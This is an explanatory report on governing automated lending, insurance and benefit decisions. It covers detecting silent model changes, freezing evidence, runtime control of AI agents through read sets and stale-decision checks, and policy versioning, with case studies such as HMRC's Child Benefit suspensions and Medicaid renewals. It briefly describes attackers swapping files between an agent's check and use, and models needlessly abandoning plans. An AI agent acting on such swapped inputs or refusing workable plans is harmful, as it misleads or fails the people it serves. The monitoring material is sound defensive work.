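Researchers have looked for more sensitive or cheaper tests. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin statistically compared answers from an endpoint with answers from a trusted copy of the model's weights. They tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights. A customer can make this comparison only if the model is open. For a closed model, the customer has to compare current answers with ones it saved earlier.

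*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Timothée Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that tracks the probabilities a model assigns to possible words, which change well before the answer does. In the employment letter, the probability of "consistent" could fall from 0.58 to 0.55 and it would still be the most likely word. The test asks for a single token, repeats the request to average out the small numerical differences, and compares the averages over time. It could detect one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the provider discloses the probabilities, and some do not.

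Tests of this kind cannot show whether a change matters. The most sensitive ones will also detect harmless changes, such as a move to new hardware, and staff who repeatedly investigate harmless changes may start to ignore the alarms. It would be sensible to use the cheap test to decide when to run the expensive one, which uses old letters with known answers.

### The same model in a different arrangement

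A lender can keep the weights and settings the same and still change its decisions by rearranging which agent does what. Han compared two arrangements of the small Llama model at temperature zero. In one, a single agent read the case and chose an action. In the other, three of ten agents read the case, the rest worked from reports passed from agent to agent, and the last agent chose. Each arrangement made the same decisions on every run, but the two chose the same action in only 16 of the 32 cases. Each case offered two or three possible actions, so two random guesses would have agreed in a third to a half of the cases.

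The disagreement depends partly on the jobs given to the agents. Several had instructions to look for risks, compliance problems or counterarguments, so it isn't surprising that the group decided differently. Han claims that structure has an effect, but not that groups of agents are always more cautious. The lender's baseline has a line for the workflow because an engineer who adds a "critic" to improve quality may also be changing credit policy.

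Longer chains also made repeatability misleading. When Han left the temperature unset and increased the number of agents, the share of runs giving the usual action fell from 0.912 with one agent to 0.750 with five, then rose to 0.875 with forty. Consistency recovered largely because the system stopped telling cases apart. With forty agents, it escalated all eight money-laundering cases, some of which the single agent had cleared. Its score for how much actions varied within a case type had dropped from 0.324 to 0.086, where 0 means that every case of a given type gets the same action and 1 means an even spread.

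These figures come from a small model. Adding agents lengthened the text and widened the network as well as deepening the chain, so the study can't show which of these caused the damage. The 0-to-1 measure is also unreliable. For the eight-billion-weight model with forty agents, using three repetitions instead of five raised it from 0.214 to 0.414. The experiment does support a rule that a lender measuring repeatability should also check that its system still gives different answers to cases that deserve them.

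### Should regulators require a deterministic model?

Regulators of medicine manufacturing have been arguing about whether to require two of these properties, fixed weights and repeatable output. The July 2025 draft of Annex 22 from the European Commission and PIC/S covers only static models, whose weights do not change during use, and only deterministic ones, which give identical outputs for identical inputs. Other models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", which are uses in good manufacturing practice with a "direct impact" on patients, products or data. The draft also excludes generative AI and large language models by name from critical uses, but a factory could use them for other work if a qualified person took responsibility for the output.

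A deterministic system is easier to inspect. An inspector needs to test each input only once until somebody changes the system, and a different output on a later run reveals a change. With a probabilistic model, the factory has to repeat each test many times and debate the uncertainty that remains.

A deterministic model can still accept a vial in one photograph and reject it in the next, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice and even a slight shift in the light can change the result. The factory still has to test how often the model is wrong on new pictures, as it would with a probabilistic model. The draft's exclusion also doesn't quite follow from its definition. A language model running at temperature zero, on the kind of software that He and colleagues wrote, would give identical outputs for identical inputs, but the draft would still exclude it.

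The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, objected on broader grounds. In its consultation response, ISPE (2025) asked regulators to allow dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical work if manufacturers evaluated them rigorously and justified their use by risk. It argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude because risk comes in degrees, and that the draft never defines "direct impact". It also warned that a ban would hold back innovation, but that argument would apply to almost any restriction. The complaint about "direct impact" is stronger because the whole exclusion depends on that term.

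Drapeau adds that the industry already validates processes that vary. A potency test that uses living cells does not give the same reading twice, and manufacturers control it with limits, monitoring and trained staff. They need continuity, meaning that the system in use tomorrow is close enough to the one they tested. On this view, an unseen change by the provider of a hosted model is a bigger problem than variable output, because it breaks that continuity.

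Drapeau proposes qualifying a named person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassessing the qualification when any of those changes. This gives change control a specific combination to track, but it relies heavily on the reviewer. Drapeau concedes that people tend to trust automated output and cannot easily spot a mistake that is stated confidently. The drug maker in Pharmaceutical Online's account had this problem when its reviewers approved one plausible fault grade after another.

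The objections had some effect. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), a report on an April 2026 industry conference, notes that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, O'Connell (2026) reports an interview with Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the European Medicines Agency's group of manufacturing inspectors. Cuddy said the drafters would consider changing the annex's test from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects product quality and patients, and how the manufacturer can reduce the risk.

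At a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked outside experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and whether guardrails, which are controls that block or flag bad output, could stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. If the experts could name such decisions, a narrower ban on those uses might replace the ban on types of model.

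The final text had not appeared when Pharmaceutical Online reviewed the draft on 4 November 2026. According to Drapeau, the inspectors' group had planned to send the Commission a final version in the last quarter of the year. Publication is now planned for early 2027. Until then, the exclusion remains the only published position, but it is a draft and is not binding. A manufacturer choosing a model now for critical work can avoid most of the uncertainty by choosing a static, deterministic one, since neither side in the dispute has proposed forbidding such models.

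## Freezing the facts of a case

Even with a fixed model, the lender still has to freeze the facts of each case and check them again before it pays.

### From cut-off to payment

Suppose the Monday in the loan example is 6 July, and the lender sets a cut-off of 14:00 for the applicant's case. The work then runs in this order:

1. Set the cut-off. Evidence that reached the lender by 14:00 counts towards the decision. Anything later goes into the file with its time of arrival, but the system leaves it out for now.
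2. Copy the evidence. The system saves the values and documents themselves, because a link leads to whatever is there on the day someone follows it.
3. Record the sources. Each item gets the name of its supplier, the time of retrieval, the date the fact refers to and a hash.
4. Decide from the copy. The model and the policy rules read only the saved items and make no fresh lookups.
5. Check before acting. Shortly before Friday's payment, the system asks the suppliers again and compares their answers with the copy. If something relevant has changed, the lender reopens the case.

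Without a cut-off, one decision can use two versions of the same fact. If the payroll correction had arrived on Monday afternoon, the scoring model might have used $52,000 while an affordability rule used $46,000, and nobody could have said which income the lender's approval was based on.

The lender has to save retrieved passages exactly as they entered the prompt, in the same order and with any cuts the software made to fit them in. For example, the language model that reads the applicant's employment letter might also retrieve two paragraphs of the lender's guidance on discretionary pay. If the overnight job then replaces that guidance, a record of the document's title is no longer enough to find the text the model used.

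The final check can also fail to produce an answer, for example because the payroll company's server is down on Friday. *StateWise* (2026), a method for checking an AI agent's stored information before the agent acts, classifies each recorded premise as valid, defective or unresolved, and looks for further evidence on the unresolved ones. If a lender's software allows only "changed" and "unchanged", it will probably record a failed lookup as "unchanged", and the lender will pay.

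### When a fact was true and when the system learned it

Every fact in the file has two dates. One is the date from which it applies in the world, and the other is the date on which the lender recorded it. Here is the applicant's income, with a pay rise added to the example:

| Lender recorded it | Annual income | Applies from | Reason for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 July | $52,000 | 1 January | First figure, with a bonus counted as salary |
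| Tuesday 7 July | $46,000 | 1 January | The payroll company's correction |
| Thursday 9 July | $48,000 | 1 August | The employer announces a pay rise |

An examiner checking what the lender had on file when it approved the loan needs the first row, while one checking what the applicant earned that day needs the second. The pay rise is already on file on Friday but has not yet taken effect. A database that keeps only the newest figure would wrongly return $48,000 to both examiners, so the lender should add a row for every correction and never overwrite an existing row.

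In 2019, Texas compared driver-licence records with its voter rolls to find people who were not citizens. According to The Week's *Federal judge halts Texas' 'ham-handed' voter purge*, the secretary of state listed about 98,000 voters as possibly ineligible. At least 25,000 of them had become citizens after applying for a licence. The licence records were accurate on the day of the application, but the state used them as evidence of current citizenship status. The U.S. District Court (2019) found that "perfectly legal naturalized Americans" had received threatening letters, and it temporarily stopped the purge.

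The calculation date is part of the evidence for a decision, since a model may need it to work out how long ago someone missed a payment. According to CFPB (2025), an order by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau against the credit bureau Equifax, a code change on 17 March 2022 made some of the company's scoring models calculate from a fixed date instead of the current one. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and for 139,000 of them the drop was 25 points or more. Thousands may have had worse offers of credit as a result. Equifax began to investigate on 22 March but did not fully fix the fault until 8 April, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General (2024), a settlement with the company. A lender that stores the calculation date with each decision could find such a fault by looking for a date that repeats from one day to the next.

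### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers use "time-of-check to time-of-use" for the interval in which something can change after a program has checked it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this problem in AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. For instance, an agent might check a settings file and then use it after an attacker has swapped it. Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark of 66 tasks and found that combining three defences reduced the share of runs with such a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

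For a business decision, the interval can last days, and the problem can arise without an attack. In *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026) identify six points in time for each decision. For the loan, these are when the payroll company writes the income figure, when the lender last verifies it, when the lender decides, when the lender can last stop the payment, when the payment is made, and the day the outcome becomes clear. The last chance to stop the payment is easy to forget, and a check that runs after it is too late to prevent the payment.

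Better evidence on Monday cannot rule out changes by Friday. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds after time t is e^(−λt). Suppose an income figure has a 1% chance per day of changing. The probability that it still holds four days later, on Friday, is e^(−0.04), or about 96%, even if the lender verified it one second before deciding on Monday. With ten independent facts of this kind, the probability that all still hold is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so in about a third of such cases at least one would have changed by Friday.

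An approval's age alone is a poor guide to whether it still holds, which is a reason to be cautious about letting every approval expire after a fixed time, such as 48 hours. *Approved Too Late* (2026) measured, in five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running, how often an approval would have come out differently after the same delay. The share ranged from 5.3% to 48.4%. A loan approval that depends on a settled court record can safely last longer than one that depends on this week's bank balance.

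### The read set and the stale decision

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) uses an insurance claim as an example. An AI agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the insurer pays, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the insurer can no longer rely on it.

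To catch this, the control software keeps a read set, which is the recorded list of facts, rules and approvals that a decision used, each with its value and version. With invented version numbers, the read set for the claim might look like this:

| Item | Value at approval | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss | $4,800 | First estimate |
| Limit for approval without senior review | Below $5,000 | Policy version 8 |
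| Agent's authority | May approve below the limit | Authority register 3 |
| Required documents | All present | Checklist 5 |

The software records the revised estimate in the case log, where it can add entries but nobody can delete them. Because the estimated loss is in the read set, the software marks the approval as a stale decision, one that was valid when made but whose read set has since changed. It reruns the decision with $7,200, holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the software checks all the current requirements again before releasing the money.

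Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the amount with the limit at the moment of payment would also have caught the $7,200. The read set matters more when a value changes and then changes back. Suppose the estimate rises to $7,200 on Tuesday and returns to $4,800 on Wednesday. A simple comparison would allow the payment. Under the read-set rule, the old approval stays stale because the agent gave it without knowing about the events that changed the estimate, so the insurer needs a new decision. That extra work is wasted if the $7,200 was only a typing error.

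The facts can still change between the last check and the payment. Database engineers guard against this with a conditional write, in which the receiving system accepts an instruction only if the record still has the version the sender checked. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, tested this with an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a limit of £100. They changed the refund policy between the final check and the refund 100 times. The receiving system let all 100 refunds through when it compared only the order's version, but rejected all 100 when it also compared the policy's version.

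An outside bank will not compare versions of a payroll record for the lender. The lender can check the record immediately before it sends the instruction, which shortens the time between the check and the bank acting on the instruction but does not eliminate it.

### A replay of 42 invented cases

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 scripted cases, each an ordered list of facts, approvals and proposed actions. Something went wrong in 27 of the cases, and the other 15 were clean. One configuration judged each proposed action only once, while the other kept read sets and checked again after relevant changes.

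By the end of the scripts, 23 of the 43 proposed actions were ones that should not go ahead. With the first configuration, 15 of them took effect anyway. With read sets, only 1 did. That action was valid when it left the system, but the facts changed before it was complete, so the software had to compensate for it afterwards. Referrals to a person rose from 5 to 14.

The result is weaker than it looks. The authors wrote both the cases and the rules, and they built the comparison system so that it could not re-check actions. It was therefore certain to let through the 15 actions that became faulty after the agent proposed them. Both configurations stopped the other eight of the 23, which were already faulty when proposed. Two of the four authors have email addresses at runctrl.ai, a company domain, so they may have a commercial interest in such software. The authors did not test their design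 against a system that applies the current rules at the moment of payment, and they concede that such a system could detect many of the same changes.

The rise in referrals also depends on the scripts, because nearly two-thirds of the cases contained a failure. An insurer whose claims mostly go smoothly would see a smaller rise. Some of the extra work would still be unnecessary. In one clean case, the amount changed but stayed within the same limit, and the software held the action even though it then had no reason to refuse it.

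### Reopening on any change or only on relevant ones

The simplest safe rule is to reopen a case whenever anything in the file changes. Bhadane and colleagues compared it with their own rule, which reopens a case only when something in the read set changes. Both rules caught all 15 stale approvals among the 42 cases, but the simpler rule led to 23 repeat decisions and theirs led to 19.

The difference was much larger in five additional cases, in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval and no approval was stale. The any-change rule caused 74 repeat decisions and five unnecessary cancellations, while the relevant-change rule caused none. The authors had again decided which events were irrelevant, so the comparison assumes that the read set is correct.

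A third rule is narrower still. Lyu and colleagues record the conditions that justify an action, such as "the amount does not exceed the limit", and stop the action only if a change makes one of them false. Applied to the £80 refund, the three rules give different results:

| Change after the approval | Reopen on any change | Reopen if the read set changes | Stop if a condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
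| The customer's display name changes | Reopen | Keep | Keep |
| The refund limit falls from £100 to £90 | Reopen | Reopen | Keep |
| The refund limit falls from £100 to £50 | Reopen | Reopen | Stop |
| Another worker issues the refund | Reopen | Reopen | Stop |

In a test of 210,000 runs, an agent that restarted after every change released no invalid actions, but it also redid all 84,000 cases in which the change was harmless. The condition-based method released no invalid actions either, and it redid none of those cases. However, the runs repeat only 15 invented situations, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the perfect score is mainly evidence that the program follows its rules.

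Speed is not a good reason to choose the narrow rule. With 4,093 items in the record, Lyu and colleagues rechecked the affected conditions in 9.3 microseconds and all the conditions in about 2,600 microseconds, and an insurer would not notice either delay. The bigger problem with reopening cases too often is that it gives reviewers more work and makes claimants wait longer for their money.

Whichever rule the insurer picks, the software should compare the contents of items, not their dates. *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* (2026) tested 24 invented cases, including some that changed a policy but kept its old timestamp. In three of four such cases, a tool that redoes work only when a file has a newer timestamp kept an old decision or justification. It renewed the check in the fourth because another document had a newer date. Comparing contents gave the right result in all 24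 cases. In another case from the study, the evidence changed but the amount calculated from it did not. A read set that holds only the amount would miss the change, so each entry needs its source as well as its value.

### Dependencies that nobody listed

Reopening only on relevant changes works as long as the list of relevant items is complete. Suppose the insurer's approval also depends on the policy still being in force, but the read set doesn't include the policy's status. On Wednesday the customer cancels the policy. The software compares the read set with the current file, finds every listed item unchanged, and pays the claim. Under the any-change rule, the cancellation would have reopened the case if it had reached the file.

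Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of missing links by removing the one critical link from a random share of cases. When it was missing from 1%, 5% and 10% of cases, the system wrongly released 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the invalid actions, respectively. The error rate roughly equals the omission rate because the software has no other check to catch a dependency that isn't recorded.

Some dependencies are hard to list because they are indirect. In an example from Merimi and colleagues, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces that the Gorran substation will shut down from 19:50. The substation supplies the restaurant's district, but the notice mentions neither the restaurant nor the district. Of the decisive notices that used another name for something the plan depended on, the researchers found only 37.5% by matching news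 against the text of such decisions.

Results improved when a model wrote three to eight "watch conditions" with each decision, describing events that would spoil the plan. Matching news against these conditions as well found 92% of the decisive notices and produced 20 misleading matches. Searching all the stored background facts found every decisive notice but produced 89 misleading matches. The test used fictional news and plans. Delivering the right notice was not always enough, since two of the models abandoned the plan every time they received notice of a disruption that would end before the planned activity.

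The cautious course for the insurer is to have the software record every item it supplies to the agent, though this would reopen more cases. It would still miss the cancelled policy if the agent never looked at the policy's status. The insurer could find such omissions by taking a random sample of cases that the read-set rule did not reopen and deciding them again on the full current file. If the outcome differs and no listed item has changed, the list is missing an item that staff can add.

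### When the frozen file is wrong

The main objection to freezing evidence is that it can preserve a mistake. The file may be false or incomplete at the cut-off, and the formal procedure can make it look more reliable than it is. The $52,000 figure would have a matching hash even though it was wrong. Staff who have followed every step may also be slower to listen when the applicant says it is wrong.

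A right to correct the file gives applicants some protection. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau that receives a dispute must investigate within 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time. It must then record the item's current status or delete it. This is too slow to protect someone whose loan the lender decides and pays out within a week, so the lender needs its own faster correction process and a rule for reopening refusals once a correction arrives.

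The right also depends on how the bureau stores corrections. Equifax normally suppressed a deleted item, which kept it out of reports but left a trace that could block its return. In some circumstances, according to the CFPB, the company erased the item completely and so could not recognise it if a supplier sent it again. Even a suppressed item could come back if the new record did not match closely enough, for example after the lender had sold the debt to another collector. A frozen file should therefore keep the false figure, marked as false and with the correction attached.

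The lender also needs a procedure for evidence that arrives after the cut-off. Suppose the applicant sends a payslip on Tuesday that proves an income of $46,000. The lender should log the payslip, mark the approval as stale and make a second decision from a second copy, linked to the first. It should not add the payslip to Monday's copy, because Monday's decision did not use it. If the payslip arrives after the payment, the lender reviews what can still be corrected. The lender also has to state when ordinary reopening ends and appeal begins, because otherwise an applicant it refuses could keep a case open indefinitely by sending one document after another.

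The third safeguard is to require more certainty about the evidence before an irreversible act. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, the system may take a reversible step under observation when some doubt remains, but it refers an irreversible one to a person. This rule is sensible, but it relies on someone classifying the act correctly. An organisation can stop a payment today and restore it with arrears next month with no loss in its accounts, but a family that needed the money for rent may not regard the stoppage as reversible.

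### Child Benefit stopped on old travel records

In 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, investigated and describes what happened in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

People generally have to live in the United Kingdom to receive the benefit, but those who move abroad do not always tell HMRC, which might have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. The Home Office, which runs border control, held information that airlines collect from passengers before departure. The Home Office warned HMRC that these records could not establish on their own where someone lived. They included people who had booked a flight and then stayed at home.

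In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned those who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more. Experienced staff then checked the payroll tax system for signs of current UK employment, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants while it made enquiries, and judged 61% of them ineligible.

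Before the full launch in August 2025, HMRC dropped the employment check from the start of the process. The experienced staff were not available, and managers thought the check was too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them. The travel data also came to cover the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months, without anyone planning it. HMRC noticed this change only after the launch, because the proportion of claimants with a match had stayed about the same.

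The older records increased the risk of flagging claims for children born after the supposed absence. The matching also used only flights, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear never to have returned. So could people in Northern Ireland who flew abroad and came back through Dublin and across the land border. HMRC stopped each payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, and then wrote to ask for proof of residence. For travel to most European countries, the letter was 14 pages long and had more than 70 questions.

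By mid-October, press reports and calls from claimants had made the problem clear. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, apologised, and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. It also brought back a simpler employment check, and as a result automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, about 22% of the suspended claims. A check before the suspension might have spared many of those families. By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,000 of the claims (59%) as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect.

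HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making and that staff had decided on each suspension. This was therefore a computer-assisted decision, in which people acted on a list that software had produced. The missing check does not fully explain why the proportion of ineligible claims was lower than in the pilot, since confirming by telephone probably made it easier to pass. The exercise did find many invalid claims. HMRC puts the savings at £60 million, and by April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, but those sums do not measure the distress of families who lost an income without warning.

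HMRC accepted the findings and promised to carry out all the recommendations. *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, an inquiry by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, covers the same events. When HMRC restarted the intervention in March 2026, it restored the employment check at the beginning, added ferry and rail records, and excluded cases in which the child was born after the parent had apparently left. Claimants now have a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC suspends payments, so some people who really have moved abroad will receive an extra month's benefit. HMRC opened only 50 new enquiries a week at first, and staff checked the quality of every one.

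## Changing the policy rules

An organisation that changes a rule has to decide when the new version starts and what happens to cases already open. A lender that has frozen an applicant's income figure, for example, still has to decide which approval threshold to use.

### Adopted, in force and deployed

A rule has at least three dates: the day someone with authority adopts it, the day it comes into force, and the day engineers deploy it in the software. Suppose the lender's committee had adopted the 0.75 threshold on Thursday 9 July, to come into force on Monday 13 July, and an engineer had installed it on Wednesday 15 July. On Monday and Tuesday, the system would have approved applicants who scored 0.72, against the policy then in force. If the engineer had installed it straight after the vote, the system would have wrongly refused such applicants until Monday.

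The lender can avoid both errors by installing the new threshold early, storing its start date with it, and having the software pick the version by date. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that uses this approach to check an AI agent's proposed actions against policy. Every decision takes the policy version and the time of evaluation as inputs, because an organisation may know about a law well before it applies.

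A law can also take effect before anyone has explained it to the people who must carry it out. On 4 July 2025, the United States narrowed the groups of non-citizens eligible for food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), effective that day. The federal agency in charge issued guidance on 31 October. When the agency calculates states' error rates, it normally excludes mistakes they make with a new rule in the first 120 days. It counted from 4 July, so this grace period ended on 1 November, one day after the guidance was issued.

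A group of states sued, and a federal court ruled in September 2026 that the grace period could not start before the guidance, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USDA issues OBBBA implementation memo limiting SNAP eligibility*. The court also found that the guidance misread the law by listing refugees and some other groups as ineligible even after they became permanent residents. A state that had programmed its system to follow the guidance exactly on the day it arrived would have applied the wrong rule.

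### Which version governs an open case

A transition rule states which version of the policy rules applies to cases that span a change. This can be the version in force when the person applied, when the office decided, or when the event behind the case took place.

In an invented example, a city helps households with an income below $30,000 to replace a broken boiler. On 1 August it lowers the limit to $27,000. Three households each have an income of $28,000:

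| Household | Boiler broke | Applied | Decided | Rule at event | Rule at application | Rule at decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 10 July | 20 July | 5 August | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Baker | 25 July | 3 August | 12 August | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Chen | 8 July | 14 July | 30 July, and again on 6 August | Pay | Pay | Depends which decision counts |

The city refused the Chens the grant in July because it had wrongly recorded their income as $31,000, and it reopened the case when they sent a correction. If the second decision uses the August limit, they will lose the grant because of the city's own mistake. A transition rule based on the decision date therefore needs a provision for reopened cases.

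Applying the rule in force at the time of decision is simplest for the office, because it runs one version at a time and its new policy takes effect at once. But the outcome then depends on how fast staff work. The Abbotts would have received the grant if the city had decided within ten days.

Deciding each case under the rules in force when the person applied gives applicants more certainty, since they can read the rules before they apply and an official's delay cannot subject them to worse ones. However, the office has to run both the old and new rules until it clears the backlog, and it may get a rush of applications just before the change.

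Applying the rule in force when the event happened suits insurance and many benefits, where the event creates the entitlement. Neither side can easily choose when a boiler breaks. But the office must keep old versions of the rules usable for as long as late claims can arrive, and the date of a breakdown is harder to prove than the date on an application.

In *Odelola v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2009), the House of Lords had to decide whether to apply the immigration rules in force on the date of application or those in force on the date of decision. Dr Odelola, a surgeon who had qualified in Nigeria, applied on 17 January 2006 to stay in the United Kingdom as a postgraduate doctor. She met the rules at the time and paid a £335 fee. On 3 April, new rules limited this permission to people with British medical degrees but did not mention pending applications. Officials refused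 her application on 26 April. Her lawyers argued that the January rules should apply unless the new ones said otherwise.

All five judges decided against Dr Odelola. They treated the immigration rules as a statement of how the minister currently intends to use her powers, so the latest version governs every decision unless it provides otherwise. Lord Brown contrasted this with welfare benefits, where an earlier court had held that a man was still entitled to an allowance even though Parliament had repealed it before he claimed it. The judges also thought the government should refund Dr Odelola's fee, because she had paid it relying on rules that officials then changed. A refund is a cheap way to reduce the unfairness when an organisation applies new rules to pending cases.

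Transition rules can treat groups differently. Under the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Implementation of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025*, states had to apply the new limits to new applicants immediately but to existing households only when they next renewed. People who kept their benefits in the meantime do not have to repay them. This avoids cutting anyone off in the middle of an award, but two families in the same circumstances could get different decisions for a while.

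### Cases with no version, or with two

Suppose the city's notice applies the old limit to applications *decided* before 1 August and the new limit to applications *made* on or after 1 August. The Abbotts applied in July and got their decision in August, so neither limit applies to them. If the notice instead applies the old limit to applications *made* before 1 August and the new limit to applications *decided* on or after that day, both limits apply.

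The software will still produce an answer when two policy versions match a case or when none does. With two, it may use whichever the programmer listed first, and with none, it may fall back on a default that nobody chose for this purpose. Bhadane and colleagues class this as a separate type of failure. Their control software selects a policy version only if its date, transition rule and scope all fit the case, and otherwise pauses the action.

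Staff can find these faults before release by checking a short list of date patterns. The event comes before the application, and the application before the decision, so a single change can fall in only four places: before all three dates, between the first two, between the last two, or after all three. Staff must confirm that exactly one version applies in each pattern. Two changes in quick succession give ten patterns. The list also needs a case dated on the changeover day and a reopened case like the Chens'.

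A general rule with an exception is a safe way to draft the notice. The British immigration rules of 1994 applied to all decisions from 1 October, except those on applications made before that day. The notice can also tie the change to a date already in the calendar. According to NASDDDS's *CMS Guidance on 6 Month Redeterminations*, the United States will begin checking the eligibility of most adults in one Medicaid group every six months, starting with renewals *scheduled* on or after 1 January 2027. A renewal due in December stays under the old rule even if staff finish it late.

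### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

A programmer can write the city's income limit as a condition that the software tests, such as "income is less than 27,000". The city could also put the rule into a language model's prompt, as an instruction to approve households below the limit. The two forms need different controls:

| | Rule in code | Rule in a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A numbered file with a start date | A numbered file with a start date, plus the model release and settings that interpret it |
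| Test | Cases on each side of every limit, usually run once | Many cases in varied wording, each run several times |
| Link to the legal text | A clause number beside each condition, with a test for each clause | A clause number beside each instruction, though the model may cite a clause without applying it |
| Typical failure | Applies a wrong reading to everyone | Applies a right reading unevenly |

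Incomes of $26,999, $27,000 and $27,001 are a good test of the limit in the coded rule. The city learns less from testing a prompt with them, because the model may handle them correctly in a tidy form but make mistakes when an applicant describes irregular earnings in a letter.

Matters that the law leaves to judgement are hard to write as code. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared coded policy engines with Gemma 4 31B, a language model, on 150 cases based on European and Austrian regulation. Two people labelled the cases independently, without seeing the systems' answers, and agreed on every one. The language model's decisions were closer to theirs, while the coded engines were more conservative. The researchers' own system is conservative partly by design, because it sends any action it does not recognise to a person. Closer agreement doesn't make the model safer if wrongly allowing an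 action does more harm than an unnecessary referral. The researchers let language models find policies and summarise evidence but keep them out of the final decision. The city could likewise use a model to extract the income from a letter and code to compare it with the limit.

Even with this division of labour, editing the prompt can change policy. Suppose an employee who is tired of trivial warnings changes "any conflict" to "any significant conflict" in the lender's prompt for checking employment letters. A letter that gives a salary of $50,500 when payroll shows $52,000 used to go to a person and now passes. The lender has become more tolerant of income discrepancies, although its credit committee never voted on the change. Correcting a spelling mistake will probably change nothing, but nobody can be sure from the wording alone, so every edit should go through the change-control loop.

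### Running past cases under both versions

Before releasing a changed rule, the lender can decide a set of past cases under the old and new versions, using the evidence it froze at the time so that only the rule differs. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call the result a "decision diff" and recommend that staff inspect the newly allowed, newly referred and newly refused cases before the new version goes live. With invented figures, 2,000 applications from June might give this result for the higher threshold:

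| Under 0.70 | Under 0.75 | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 1,180 |
| Approve | Refuse | 140 |
| Refuse | Approve | 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 680 |

There are 140 flips, and the lender would make about 11% fewer loans. Raising a threshold cannot turn a refusal into an approval, so even one case in the third row would reveal a programming mistake. Writing down the expected direction before the run helps, because people can usually think of a reason for a surprising result once they have seen it. Before testing a changed prompt, the lender should run the old prompt twice to measure how much its results normally vary.

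The count then goes to the policy owner, the person or committee responsible for the rule. An engineer can confirm that the software produced 140 new refusals, but only the owner can say whether the lender meant to refuse those people. If many of the 140 are seasonal workers with good repayment records, the owner may prefer a different rule.

This comparison misses any mistake that the old and new versions share, because a shared mistake causes no flips and the new version passes. To find such a mistake, someone has to work out the right answers from the legal text and compare the software's answers with them.

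### The Medicaid renewal failure of 2023

States run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, under federal rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress required states to keep everyone enrolled, and membership rose from about 64 million to 86 million. States could start removing people again in April 2023, after checking whether each was still eligible.

Federal rules require a state to begin with an automatic check, known as an *ex parte* renewal, using information it already holds, such as wage records. If that information shows that a person is eligible, the state must renew coverage without asking the person for anything. Otherwise, the state sends a form, and the person can lose coverage by not returning it.

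The regulation requires this check for "each individual", but many states had programmed it for the whole household. Suppose a mother and her son have an income of 180% of the federal poverty level. In most states the limit for an adult like her is at or below 133%, while the median limit for children is 255%. The automatic check should renew the boy's coverage and send a form about his mother. A household-level system could not renew both, so it sent a form for both and ended coverage for both if no form came back, even though the state already had the information showing that the boy was eligible.

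The US Digital Service (USDS), a team of government technologists, found the fault while helping states improve their renewal software. *Individual/household determinations*, a USDS guide for people working on these systems, lists signs of the fault, such as a flag on one family member blocking the whole case or the software applying the adult income limit to children. Some systems also filtered out entire households before the eligibility rules ran, so testing only the rules would not have exposed the problem.

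In a letter dated 30 August 2023, *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible, told every state to test its renewal logic and report any fault by 13 September. States with the fault had to stop removing affected people for unreturned forms, restore their coverage from the date it ended, and repair their systems. If a state could not quickly work out which members of a household were affected, it had to restore coverage for the whole household.

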